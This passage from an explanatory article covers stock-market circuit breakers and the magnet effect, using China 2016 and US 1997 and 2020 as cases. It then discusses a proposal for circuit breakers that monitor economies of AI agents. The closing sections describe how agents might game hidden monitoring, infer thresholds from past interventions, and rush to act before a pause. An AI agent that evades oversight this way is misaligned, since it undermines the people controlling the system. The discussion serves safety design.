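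Calibrating more carefully to old records would not correct the error, because traders had no halt to anticipate when those records were made. Chen and colleagues warn that such data can lead regulators to greatly underestimate how often a halt will occur, and so to set the threshold too close to normal prices. The modeller has to give traders a rule for responding to the halt itself, then vary the strength of that response to see how much the results change.

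The design of the trigger may also matter. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, another theoretical study, finds that a halt triggered by volatility has weaker side effects than one triggered by a price level.

### China in 2016 and the United States in 2020

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. A 5 per cent fall in a main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached both limits, the second seven minutes after trading resumed. It reached both again on 7 January, and the session lasted 30 minutes. The regulator suspended the rule the same day.

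Something similar had happened in the United States on 27 October 1997. Trading stopped for 30 minutes when the Dow had fallen by 350 points, or 4.5 per cent. Twenty-four minutes after trading resumed, the fall reached the 550-point limit, or about 7.1 per cent, and the market closed early. US exchanges then adopted much wider limits, so China's limits of 5 and 7 per cent were close to those the United States had already abandoned.

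By March 2020, the US limits were falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent, as Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) sets out. A fall of 7 or 13 per cent stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent closed the market for the day. As the pandemic spread, the 7 per cent halt took effect on four days that month, but prices did not reach the 13 per cent limit on any of them.

| | Fall that triggers the first halt | Fall that closes the market | Further fall before closure, points |
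|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1997 | 4.5% | 7.1% | 2.6 |
| China, 2016 | 5% | 7% | 2 |
| United States, 2020 | 7% | 20% | 13 |

The magnet effect could explain this pattern. When trading resumed in China, investors knew that a further fall of two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day. US investors in 2020 were much further from the next limit, so they had less reason to rush to sell. But the comparison is weak evidence because the investors, the news and the size of the shocks also differed. Bad news alone could have pushed Chinese prices through the second limit.

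The US halts of 2020 are not evidence that halting helped, either. MIT Sloan reports that Hui Chen, an economist who helped develop the magnet-effect model, questioned whether such frequent pauses were necessary during a major fundamental shock. A pause can give traders time to correct a misunderstanding or buyers time to return, but it cannot reduce the damage a pandemic does to companies.

Researchers could separate the magnet effect from the effect of bad news by comparing how prices move just before a limit and after equally large falls on days without a limit. If selling speeds up only when a limit is near, anticipation of the limit is the more likely cause. China's rule lasted only four trading days, too short for a reliable comparison by itself.

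### Circuit breakers for economies of AI agents

In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed circuit breakers for markets in which AI agents trade services and delegate tasks to one another (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, *Distributional AGI Safety*). The markets would run in a sandbox, an environment with controlled connections to the outside world. Software would monitor them for warning signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast.

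The software would respond in tiers. The lowest tier would raise transaction costs or limit the number of requests for particular agents or parts of the market, and the highest would pause all non-essential activity. Full operation would resume once a person or system had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. The proposal sets no numerical thresholds and reports no simulation of the circuit breakers.

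The crash of 2010 partly supports using transaction frequency as a warning sign, because a burst of trades with hardly any change in holdings came just before the pause. It also shows how hard it is to decide which activity is non-essential. An agent that takes on work nobody else wants may seem to create excess activity while it is preventing a pile-up elsewhere. Limiting only some agents could also move their transactions to a part of the market with fewer safeguards, as happened when one stock exchange slowed trading on its own.

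Tomašev and colleagues would hide the details of monitoring from agents so they couldn't game the system, which might also reduce any rush before a halt. But agents could learn the approximate thresholds from earlier interventions. Tiers could make this easier, because a sudden rise in transaction costs would warn agents that a full pause might follow. The incentive to act early would be stronger if nobody knew how long the pause would last. Classifying a problem could take days, as tracing the attack on Hugging Face did.

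A simulation could measure this effect by running the same agent market without a circuit breaker, with one that the agents do not know about, and with one that they do. The difference between the first two runs would be the direct effect of halting, and the difference between the last two would be the effect of anticipation. The agents would need to keep their memories over many simulated days, since a single day would give them no chance to learn when a halt is likely.
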